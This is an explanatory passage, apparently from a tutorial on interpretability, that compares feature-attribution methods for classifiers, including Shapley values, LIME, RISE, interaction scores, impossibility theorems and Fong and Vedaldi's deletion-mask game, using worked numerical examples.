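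In the OR case, A adds 0.8 if it returns first and nothing if it returns second. In the AND case, it adds nothing if it returns first and 0.8 if it returns second. The average is 0.4 in both cases, for A and for B. Changing the weights would not help, because in both cases A and B are interchangeable and the total drop is 0.8. Any method that treats interchangeable features equally and divides the whole drop between them must therefore give each 0.4. A reader cannot tell from these two numbers whether deleting A would leave the score at 0.9 or cut it to 0.1, but can read this directly from the table of removals.

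Computing an exact Shapley value requires the score for every group, which takes 2^n runs for n features. That is 8 runs for three features and more than a million for 20. SHAP and similar tools therefore estimate the average from a sample of groups.

### RISE and LIME

RISE averages over random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined a pixel's importance as the classifier's average score over all random masks in which that pixel is visible. To estimate it from N masks M_1 to M_N, they add up the masks, each multiplied by the score it produced, and divide by N times the average mask value:

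importance(pixel) ≈ Σ_i score(M_i) · M_i(pixel) / (N · average mask value)

Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask on a 7-by-7 grid, because masking each pixel independently would speckle the picture and make the number of possible masks enormous. They kept each cell with a probability of one half, enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, running the network once per mask. By comparison, the 64-pixel-wide grey square that they slid across the image 8 pixels at a time fits in only 441 positions. Even with thousands of masks, some of the maps contained background noise. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still lists the need for thousands of masks per image as the method's main drawback, and describes a variant for transformers that samples image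 tokens instead of pixels.

RISE values have no natural zero. A feature that the classifier ignores can still get a substantial value, so only differences within a map are meaningful. Suppose the two spam cases also contain a feature C that the filter ignores, and each feature is kept half the time. In the OR case, the average score is 0.9 when A is visible and 0.7 when C is visible. In the AND case, the averages are 0.5 and 0.3. The difference between A and C is 0.2 in both cases, so the two heatmaps would look identical if each were scaled from its lowest value to its highest.

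LIME fits a simple model to the results of random removals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows:

1. Divide the input into words or, for an image, into segments of similar pixels.
2. Remove random subsets of them and record the classifier's score each time.
3. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original.
4. Choose a small number of features and fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which of them are present. The coefficients are the attribution.

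With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image prediction by Inception, a large network for its time, took about ten minutes. One text classifier was 94 per cent accurate at telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The method showed that this classifier relied on words such as "Posting", from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

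The weights in step 3 can change LIME's coefficients substantially. If all four rows of the opening table count equally, a linear fit with a constant term gives A and B coefficients of 0.4 in both the OR and AND cases. If the weights fall off so steeply that only the intact email and the single removals count, the coefficients become the leave-one-out values, which are 0 in the OR case and 0.8 in the AND case. The width of the weighting therefore affects whether LIME measures the effect of removing a feature from the intact email or the average of its effects with the other feature present and absent. Covert and colleagues show that several other attribution methods are equivalent to LIME with particular settings.

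Unlike the other averages, LIME can show when a linear formula describes the classifier poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the classifier is highly non-linear near the input, and they suggest reporting how well the formula fits. In both spam cases, the equally weighted fit misses every score by 0.2 and accounts for only two-thirds of the variation. This poor fit shows that A and B interact, but not how.

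### Interaction scores

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two features departs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

This is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 in the OR case and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8 in the AND case. The sign distinguishes the two cases, which have the same averages.

The interaction between two features can depend on which other features are present, so interaction scores average over groups too. In the email with three features, the interaction between "urgent" and "prize" is −0.8 when the link is present and 0 when it is absent, which averages to −0.4. The interaction between the link and either word averages +0.4. Together these scores recover the structure of the rule, in which the words substitute for each other and each needs the link. Some indices also cover larger groups.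 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the Shapley–Taylor index, which scores all groups up to a chosen size and reduces to ordinary Shapley values when that size is one.

A negative score can also mean what Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, calls gating. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants only if they have a high income and a clean credit record. One applicant has a high income and a bad record, and the replacement values are a low income and a clean record.

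| What the model receives | OR case, A is the feature tested | Loan case, income is the feature tested |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The input with that feature replaced | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only that feature kept | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Everything replaced | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Leave-one-out gives zero in both columns, and the interaction score is the same in both. But A has no effect because B already has the same effect, whereas income has no effect because the bad record makes it irrelevant. Comparing the second row with the fourth distinguishes the two cases, because the remaining features keep the score high on their own only in the OR case.

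Oh turns these four measurements into labels such as "redundant", "gated" and "amplified". On artificial functions with known rules, interaction scores alone never distinguished substitution from gating, while the labels identified each correctly about three-quarters of the time. On eight real datasets, 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP values received different labels. That figure depends partly on the thresholds that define the labels, but it suggests the problem is common. Oh also found that Shapley interaction scores support the same labels about equally well when used together with the combined attribution of the remaining features.

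### Interactions in long texts

Interactions are especially important in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number to each word credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, although the praise comes from the two words together. Removing only "never" makes the classifier's prediction negative.

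Interactions are hard to measure because there are so many possible combinations of features. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and earlier software for interaction scores could handle only about 20 features. SPEX handled about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and choosing masks that allow those few to be decoded from the scores. It still needed about 20,000 runs for 100 features and interactions of up to five words.

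Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this roughly tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so the method masks random sets of words, records the language model's scores and trains a collection of trees to predict the score from the mask. It then calculates the interactions from the trees, which takes little compute, and keeps the strongest. About 200 were enough to reproduce the trees' accuracy on film reviews and image captions.

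Butler and colleagues tested the result by predicting scores for 1,000 new random masks per input. Across four datasets, the predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than those of a linear fit with one number per feature. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of runs grew, but the linear fit stopped. A single explanation still takes many runs, with a review of 256 words needing between 4,096 and 16,384, depending on the setting. A random mask hides about half the words, so a good test result shows only that the interactions predict scores for badly damaged texts. An investigator who cares about the intact text should confirm the main interactions by removing just those words from it.

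Measuring interactions between words can reveal enough to justify the extra computation. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP highlighted the word "trolley", which occurs twice. The strongest interactions included a negative one among "pulling", "lever" and the two uses of "trolley". This combination is typical of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it. An investigator could test that explanation by rewording the puzzle without those words and asking again.

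Thies and colleagues later improved on ProxySPEX with ProxySHAP, which also trains trees on masked outputs but extracts the interactions much faster. ProxySHAP had lower error across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, and it works with more than 1,000 features. An optional correction for the trees' mistakes helps mainly with fewer than 30 features, and it can worsen estimates for larger groups in larger inputs.

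### The impossibility theorem

The OR and AND cases are two models with the same attributions and opposite responses to a deletion. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in the journal PNAS, prove that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score for the input minus the average score over the replacement inputs.
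- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from the replacement to the input.

The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around its present value and that some replacement values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of moderate size satisfy.

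Suppose someone wants to know from an attribution whether a small rise in income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it isn't. For any rule that uses only the attribution, the theorem states that, in the worst case over the possible models,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

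A coin flip that doesn't use the model achieves exactly 1, so doing better than guessing is not guaranteed without further knowledge of the model.

The proof keeps the model unchanged near the input and changes it far away until the attribution takes any desired value. Suppose income is the only feature, an applicant earns £50,000, and the replacement income is £20,000. Model 1 returns 0.6 for every income. Model 2 returns 0.6 at £20,000, falls to 0.4 at £40,000 and rises steadily to 0.8 at £60,000, so it also returns 0.6 at £50,000. Completeness therefore requires an attribution of zero in both models. But a £5,000 raise leaves the score at 0.6 in Model 1 and increases it to 0.7 in Model 2.

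Because a worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether a feature's attribution showed which direction of change in that feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always close to guessing. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients, which measure the response to a tiny change, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, though those tests used single pixels, which is a harder task than using whole regions.

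Despite the theorem, attributions recover the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out, RISE or the deletion game because they are not complete, but this does not prove that they work. Most important for deletion tests, the theorem does not limit what an investigator can learn by running the model on the inputs in question. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten watermark pixels. Their procedure would never raise a false alarm and would detect a real response more than 90 per cent of the time, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input. In the income example, a single run at £55,000 is enough to answer the question.

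Later work extends the negative results. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down which models could have produced it. They prove that SHAP values are not informative when the model could be any decision tree, and they derive conditions under which explanations become informative. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair.

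### What a zero effect means

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two marksmen shoot a prisoner, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If a shot counts as a cause only when the prisoner would have survived without it, neither shot counts. Leave-one-out applies the same test to features, so it assigns no importance to A or B in the OR case.

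Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation avoids this conclusion by allowing other facts to change first. If the second marksman had not fired, the prisoner's death would have depended on the first. *Responsibility and blame*, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, defines a cause's responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. A voter on the winning side of a 6–5 vote has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If no such changes would make the outcome depend on a fact, its responsibility is 0.

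For the spam filter's decision, A has a responsibility of 1/2 in the OR case, because B must be removed before removing A changes the decision, and 1 in the AND case. Unlike the Shapley value, responsibility distinguishes the two cases. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, cites experiments in which responsibility predicted people's judgements of group members better than the simple test did. These experiments suggest that the measure is plausible to people, but they don't test whether it is faithful to any model.

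In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) adapt the idea to pixels but measure sufficiency. A pixel's "sufficient responsibility" is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient subset that contains it, counting only subsets that would become insufficient if any pixel were removed. This reverses the order of the two cases. A scores 1 in the OR case, where it is enough alone, and 1/2 in the AND case, where it needs B. Anyone who reports a responsibility score should therefore state which definition it uses.

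Finding these subsets exactly is infeasible for a real image, so their program, Rex, approximates them. It cuts the image into four random rectangles and runs the classifier on the 14 combinations that keep some rectangles but not all. It then subdivides the rectangles that help preserve the label, and averages the results over many random starting cuts. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of the middle, the map had two peaks, one on each side of the person. The rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", and so was the front of the bus with a small piece of the rear tyre. Covering either area leaves most of the evidence in the other, so a small drop in the classifier's score would be a poor reason to call the covered area unimportant.

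A zero from leave-one-out therefore shows only that the score did not change when this feature was replaced in this way and everything else stayed in place. The model may ignore the feature, another feature may provide the same information, or the feature may matter only under a condition that was not met. Testing the feature alone, and removing it together with its likely substitutes, can distinguish these explanations. If the investigator can group the input into ten parts, it is feasible to test all 1,024 combinations, which takes fewer runs than RISE uses for one image. A part that makes no difference in any combination is irrelevant to the score for that input and that replacement, at least at the scale of those parts.

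## Playing the original deletion game on an image

A photograph has too many pixels to test every combination of removals, so Fong and Vedaldi search for the smallest set of removals that sharply lowers the score. In one of their examples, blurring part of a picture lowers a network's probability for "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

### Explanations as rules

The method treats explanations as predictive rules. For a robin detector, one such rule is that the detector fires exactly when a picture shows a robin. This rule's error rate is the detector's error rate, so anyone who already knows what the detector is for learns little from it. "Rotating a picture does not change the output" is more informative, and its error rate is just as easy to measure. A rule that holds for rotations of up to 30 degrees also covers rotations of up to 10, so the most informative version uses the largest angle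 at which the rule still holds. Finding an explanation then resembles training a model. The investigator searches a pool of candidate rules for one that makes few errors, with a preference for simple or informative rules.

An explanation of one decision only has to hold for altered versions of one picture, and its meaning depends on which alterations it covers. An older type of heatmap shows the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Fong and Vedaldi object that this fails even for a linear classifier, because the gradient is the same for every picture. If the score is 2a + b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels, the gradient is 2 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, even in a picture where a is 0 and the first pixel adds nothing to the score. Deleting a pixel by setting it to zero lowers the score by 2a for the first pixel or b for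 the second. These amounts do depend on the picture, so Fong and Vedaldi's rules cover deletions.

### The deletion and preservation objectives

The deletion game assigns a cost to every mask and looks for the mask with the lowest cost:

cost = λ · Σ (1 − m) + score(edited picture)

Here m is the mask value of a feature, so the sum is the total amount removed, and λ is the penalty for removing one feature. The last term is the target class's score after the edit. The objective is low only if the mask removes little and leaves a low score.

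The preservation game charges for what stays in the picture and rewards a high score:

cost = λ · Σ m − score(edited picture)

Suppose a picture consists of three patches, A, B and C, and the score is 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise.

| Patches removed | Score | Deletion cost at λ = 0.1 | Deletion cost at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| any one patch | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
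| A and B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| C and either A or B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| all three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per removal, removing A and B is better than removing nothing, because the total is 0.3 instead of 0.9. With a penalty of 0.5, removing nothing is better, because the two removals add 1.0 in penalties and lower the score by only 0.8. The two options tie at a penalty of 0.4. An empty mask can therefore mean that the penalty was too high, even when the picture contains a region that matters.

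Even with the right deletion penalty, the search may miss the best mask. If it changes one patch at a time from the intact picture, it stops immediately because every first deletion raises the objective from 0.9 to 1.0. Fong and Vedaldi adjust all the mask values together by gradient descent, but this also stalls wherever small removals barely change the score. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) reports that the search usually takes hundreds of steps and sometimes gets stuck at a poor solution. Each step also requires the model's gradient, so the investigator needs access to the model's internals.

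In the three-patch example, starting with everything removed works better. The objective is then 0.4, restoring C lowers it to 0.3, and restoring A or B would raise it to at least 1.0, so the search stops at the best mask. The published method uses a similar start. In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi say they tried random and uniform starting masks before settling on a central disc just large enough to suppress the score.

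The preservation game has a different problem with the same three patches. With a penalty of 0.1 per patch kept, keeping only A gives an objective of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and so does keeping only B. Keeping both gives −0.7. The search minimizes the objective, so it returns A or B without showing that the other would have done equally well. If the score were 0.9 only when both A and B were visible, the deletion game would have this problem instead. It would remove either A or B, in a tie, while the preservation game would keep both. Running both games is therefore more informative than running one.

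On photographs, Fong and Vedaldi judged the deletion masks better by eye than the preservation masks. They suggest this is because a picture always contains some evidence to delete, whereas it is hard to raise an already low score without creating artefacts. Some of their preservation runs were also numerically unstable.

### Masks that exploit the network

A search for a mask that lowers the score while changing little of the image can succeed without removing the evidence. In a photograph of an espresso, one mask added swirls along the rim of the cup, and the probability of "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000. In a photograph of a maypole, another mask left the pole in place and put sharp marks in the sky, and the probability of "maypole" fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000. The second mask does not show that the network recognises maypoles by the sky.

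This happens because the search has so much freedom. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and a mask with a separate value for each can draw new patterns as well as remove old ones, because every partial removal changes the contrast with neighbouring pixels. The search keeps any pattern that lowers the score and adds little to the penalty. Attackers use a very similar procedure to make adversarial images, which contain small, deliberate changes that cause a network to misclassify them. Qi and colleagues note that the main difference between the two is the smoothness penalty that Fong and Vedaldi added. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) reports the same effect in a picture of a tabby cat, where a mask destroyed the correct prediction through changes almost too faint to see.

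Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measured the problem for masks that preserve a prediction. For 500 photographs, they counted the edges that appeared in the masked image but not in the original. Masks without a smoothness constraint created very many of these edges, and one made a barn appear that was not in the photograph. Strongly smoothed masks created almost none. The problem persists in newer networks, since Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found that unconstrained masks could produce the target prediction even from an all-black input.

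### Blur, jitter and smooth masks

Fong and Vedaldi restrict the search in four ways:

- They delete by blurring, because flat colours and noise more easily create sharp contrasts.
- They shift the picture at random by a few pixels while the mask stays in place, and minimise the average score. An artefact that depends on exact alignment stops working, but a mask that covers a dog's face still covers it after a small shift.
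- They search over a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarge it to the size of the picture. This leaves 784 adjustable numbers in place of 50,176.
- They charge for differences between neighbouring cells, which favours smooth, simple shapes.

The full cost is

λ₁ · Σ (1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m|^β + average score over the shifts,

where ∇m is the change in the mask from one cell to the next. They used these settings for most of their results with GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs:

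| Setting | Published value |
|---|---|
| Score | probability of the target class |
| Replacement | Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels |
| Mask | 28 × 28 cells, enlarged 8 times, then blurred with a standard deviation of 5 |
| Random shift | 0 to 3 pixels |
| Price of removal, λ₁ | 0.0001 |
| Smoothness penalty | λ₂ = 0.01, β = 3 |
| Search | 300 steps of the Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.1 |
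| Starting mask | smallest centred disc that suppresses the score by 99 per cent |

The 99 per cent is relative to the drop from blurring the whole picture. The starting disc was chosen from radii of 0 to 175 pixels, in steps of 5, and its edge was softened. If no disc reached 99 per cent, the search started with the whole picture blurred.

With these numbers, the penalty for removal is very small. If the penalties apply to the 784 cells of the coarse mask, deleting the entire picture adds only 0.078, and a cell is worth removing if this lowers the probability by more than 0.0001. The smoothness penalty has a much larger effect. A sharp edge, where the mask jumps from 1 to 0 between two cells, adds 0.01 × 1³ = 0.01, as much as removing 100 cells. The same change spread over ten equal steps adds 0.01 × 10 × 0.1³ = 0.0001. The soft outlines of the published masks therefore come largely from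 the smoothness penalty, and an investigator should not read them as the exact border of the evidence.

The smoothness penalty alone does not always prevent stray marks. The mask with marks in the sky behind the maypole was made with the same two penalty weights and the same exponent as the final method, but with a flat colour as the replacement. Kolek and colleagues also point out that a smooth mask cannot separate fine detail from whatever lies next to it. To separate a harp from the child playing it in one photograph, they had to apply a mask to the picture's edges and textures instead of its pixels.

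### An apparent error in the blur formula

The published formula for blurring contradicts the rest of the method. For a flat colour, the edited pixel is m times the original plus (1 − m) times the colour, so m = 1 keeps the pixel. For blur, the printed standard deviation at each pixel is σ₀ · m, where σ₀ = 10 is the maximum, so m = 1 blurs the pixel fully and m = 0 leaves it sharp.

Programming the formula as printed, with the penalties unchanged, gives a useless result. A mask of all ones blurs the whole picture, so the score collapses, but the penalties for removal and roughness are both zero. The search would therefore return a mask that blurs everything but is scored as if it removed nothing.

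The standard deviation should be σ₀ · (1 − m), as Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) write it in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. Covert and Lee (2022) repeat the older form in a university lecture, *Removal-based explanations*, although they also treat a mask of all ones as the intact picture.

Qi and colleagues use another version, in which the edited picture is m times the original plus (1 − m) times a fully blurred copy. The two versions agree when m is 0 or 1 but differ in between, so their results are not interchangeable. At m = 0.5, the corrected formula gives a moderately blurred picture, while the blend keeps every sharp edge at about half its contrast.

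### Checking the masks with other edits

A mask that exploits an artefact should stop working when the edit changes. To check their masks for this, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, converted them to keep-or-remove masks at a range of cut-offs, and used them to edit 5,000 ImageNet pictures with blur, a flat colour and noise. The score fell quickly as the cut-off rose for all three replacements, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks do not depend on fine details of their shape or on one replacement. However, the test did not include other regions of the same size, so it does not show how much of the fall came simply from removing more of the picture.

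Another experiment did compare regions. For each heatmap, the researchers drew the tightest box around the pixels above a threshold, blurred the box, and recorded how far the score fell. They then found the smallest box that removed 80, 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the score, with the score rescaled so that the intact picture gets 1 and the fully blurred picture gets 0. (The printed formula for this rescaling gives 0 and −1, apparently another slip.) At all four levels, the deletion masks produced smaller boxes on average than occlusion, Grad-CAM and four other methods.

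The box is a useful check because its shape is too simple to contain an adversarial pattern. But the comparison favours the deletion game because it measures how much blurring suppresses the classifier's score, and the game's masks were optimised for that.

### Animal faces and a spoon

Fong and Vedaldi noticed in their masks of animals that faces seemed to matter more than feet. They tested this on 3,558 pictures from 76 animal classes in which people had marked the visible eyes and feet. They averaged the mask values in a 5-by-5-pixel window around each mark, with lower values meaning more removal. The average was lower at the eyes than at the feet in all 76 classes, but the size of the difference varied widely. The value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers and 1.07 times for bison.

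| Animals | Classes | Average ratio, feet to eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 |
| Medium mammals | 14 | 3.49 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 |
| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 |

The consistency across classes makes it likely that the network relied more on the head than on the feet. It is weaker evidence that the network relied on the eyes specifically, because one cell of the coarse mask covers 8 by 8 pixels and the smoothness penalty spreads removal to the neighbouring cells. The starting disc may also have contributed to this result. If photographers tend to place an animal's head nearer the centre than its feet, the search begins with the head already removed. Repeating the measurement from a different starting mask would test this.

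The best-known example is a picture of chocolate sauce, a label to which the network gave a probability of 0.610. The mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, which a viewer might expect to be the main evidence. Blurring a box chosen out of curiosity, apparently around the jar, lowered the probability to 0.351, while blurring a box based on the mask lowered it to 0.015.

Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the examples they examined. The two boxes support the claim that the score for this picture depended more on the region with the spoon than on the other region. It is a hypothesis that the training pictures explain this. Counting the spoons and jars in those pictures would test half of the hypothesis, and adding spoons to unrelated pictures would test whether the network responds to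 a spoon without sauce.

They used the same kind of check to settle a disagreement between heatmaps for a picture of a pickup truck. Another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability of the "pickup" label from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the deletion mask lowered it to 0.018. The bumper therefore did not support the label in this picture.

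Masks can also be informative when the network is wrong. GoogLeNet recognised only 8 per cent of the 50 validation pictures labelled "sunglasses", but the masks for that class covered the glasses in most of them. The network responded to the right object but gave other classes higher scores. The supplement also shows cases where the method failed. The mask covered only a small part of a vestment and of a passenger car, and the search did not converge for a holster that was hard even for people to make out.

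### Detecting adversarial images

Masks for adversarial images looked abnormal, so Fong and Vedaldi trained a second network to tell clean images from adversarial ones using only their heatmaps. With deletion masks, it was right 93.6 per cent of the time, well above its accuracy with the other heatmaps they tried. They used 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, and the adversarial images all came from one type of attack.

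That attack was designed without regard to the explanation. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes attacks that search for a picture that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label and that also produces a chosen heatmap. These attacks work against deletion masks and several other explanation methods. The 93.6 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how well such a detector would do against an attacker who knows about it.

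When the masks were applied to the adversarial images, the network's original label returned to first place in 40.64 per cent of 5,000 cases and was among the top five in every case. Blur removes fine noise wherever it is applied, so blurring a different region might also have restored the label. Fong and Vedaldi do not report that comparison.

### Finding whole objects

Researchers often judge heatmaps by whether they highlight the object that people see. Fong and Vedaldi ran two such tests, and their method did better than occlusion in one and worse in the other.

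The localisation test compared a box drawn from each heatmap with a box drawn by people, for about 50,000 ImageNet pictures. A box counted as an error if the overlap was less than half of the total area covered by the two boxes. The pixels for the heatmap's box were chosen in three ways: those above a fixed value, the strongest pixels that together held a fixed share of the heatmap's total, and those above a multiple of its mean. The game was changed for this test to minimise the summed scores of the top five classes and to penalise removal ten times as heavily, so that the masks would cover more of the object and have sharper outlines. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

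| Choice of pixels | Deletion game, adapted | Deletion game, default | Occlusion | Excitation backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 44.0 | 48.4 | 51.2 | 46.1 |
| Share of total | 43.1 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 38.7 |
| Multiple of mean | 43.2 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 39.0 |

The deletion game beat occlusion under every rule, even with the default settings. Excitation backprop, which traces a signal backwards through the network's layers, beat both under two rules.

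The pointing test measures only whether the highest point of the heatmap lies on an object of the right class. On about 20,000 pictures from COCO, a collection in which many scenes contain several objects, the adapted deletion game succeeded 37.49 per cent of the time, occlusion 44.50 per cent, and always pointing at the centre of the picture 27.93 per cent. On pictures with small target objects and objects of other classes, the deletion game succeeded 30.64 per cent of the time and occlusion 36.45 per cent.

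Fong and Vedaldi reply that they did not expect to do especially well on either test, because the game is meant to find the smallest part that matters or a misleading correlation, not whole objects. This is a fair answer for localisation, because a mask that covers only a dog's face could be completely faithful and still produce a box that is too small.

The reply is less convincing for pointing, where a single point on the dog's face is enough. A faithful map would miss only if the network relied mainly on something outside the object. The paper's own variants of occlusion also count against the reply. One slid blurred discs across the picture instead of grey squares and scored 45.41 per cent. Another tried randomly placed discs of different sizes, kept the 10 per cent that lowered the classifier's score most, and pointed at the centre of the smallest. This crude search for small deletions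 with a large effect scored 42.31 per cent. Looking for small regions therefore cannot account for most of the shortfall.

The more likely causes are the search and its penalties. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that the penalties produced poor masks for very small objects, and that the principle may be sound even though their implementation struggled. The scoring may also have contributed. Many pixels of a deletion mask can share the same extreme value. When that happened, Fong and Vedaldi averaged the pixels' positions, and the average of two separate regions can fall outside both.

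### How far the settings shape the result

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how much the masks change when only the settings change. They used 1,735 pictures that all of their networks classified correctly, and varied the blur, the number of search steps and the random seed. All three affected the masks. Stronger blur made the masks for an ordinary network more scattered, while the number of steps affected accuracy most. When they scored the masks by restoring the highlighted pixels first, the average score varied 74 times as much with the number of steps, and 16.6 times as much with the blur, as it did with the seed.

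The seed matters only if the starting mask is random. The published method starts from the centred disc, which makes the result repeatable but not more faithful. Bansal and colleagues argue that the disc strongly biases the search towards one type of explanation. They also found that masks were more stable for networks trained to resist adversarial changes, and that searches on those networks settled within about 10 steps. This fits the view that artefacts in ordinary networks cause part of the instability, although such training also changes a network in other ways.

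An investigator should repeat the original game from several starting masks and with at least two blur strengths, then blur a plain box around the region that the masks share. If the score drops sharply, the conclusion no longer depends on the details of any one mask.

Repeated runs do not determine what λ₁ and λ₂ should be. As Fong and colleagues point out, the objective function adds a score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the masks. Their later version fixes the area in advance and searches only for the mask with the greatest effect.

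## Later versions of the deletion game

The original game takes hundreds of steps for every picture, fills removed areas with blur, adds up quantities with no common unit, and smooths away fine detail. Researchers have since fixed each of these problems, but the fixes often introduced new ones.

### A network that draws the masks

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, by Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal, appeared in the same year as the original game and removes the need to run a new search for each picture. It calls the target of the preservation game the smallest sufficient region and the target of the deletion game the smallest destroying region. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region contained little more than part of one seal's whiskered face, yet the classifier was over 90 per cent confident. The destroying region was much larger because deleting it had to remove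 all the evidence of seals.

Dabkowski and Gal look for one mask that does both jobs. If M is 1 in the region marked as important, its cost is

λ₁ · roughness(M) + λ₂ · average(M) − log(score with only M kept) + λ₃ · (score with M removed)^λ₄

with weights of 10, 0.001 and 5 and an exponent of 0.3. The small exponent keeps up the pressure on scores that are already low. When the score falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the last term falls by 0.63, but with an exponent of 1 it would fall by only 0.045.

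Combining the two games loses some information. Running them separately can show whether either of two informative patches is enough for the classification or both are needed. The combined objective favours a mask with both patches in either case.

Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures to produce low-loss masks, instead of minimising the loss for one picture at a time. The network takes a picture and a class and returns a mask in a single pass, at more than 100 pictures per second. When they always supplied the correct class, the network learned to ignore the class and mask the dominant object, so they supplied a false class 30 per cent of the time and penalised any mask the network drew for it. They also varied the replacement, using blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network could not adapt to one kind of replacement.

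On the localisation test for GoogLeNet, the masks had an error rate of 36.9 per cent, against 43.1 per cent for the original game. Dabkowski and Gal also cropped each picture to the tightest box around the mask, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. They scored the result as log(area) − log(probability), where the area is a fraction of the picture, with a minimum of 0.05. Lower scores are better, and the masks scored 0.318, compared with 0.284 for boxes drawn by people and 0.645 for a central box covering half the picture. The crop is a useful safeguard because a plain rectangle cannot carry an adversarial pattern.

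The new weakness is that the explanation comes from a second model. The masking network contains a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to recognise objects, so it could outline an object that the classifier under study barely uses. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their network may have biases. They also trained one from scratch on small pictures and still got clear masks, but a clear mask does not necessarily show what the classifier used. An explanation of one decision should be specific to that picture, though Dabkowski and Gal regard masks from a separate search as overfitted to one picture. A network trained on many pictures may miss an unusual reason for a single decision.

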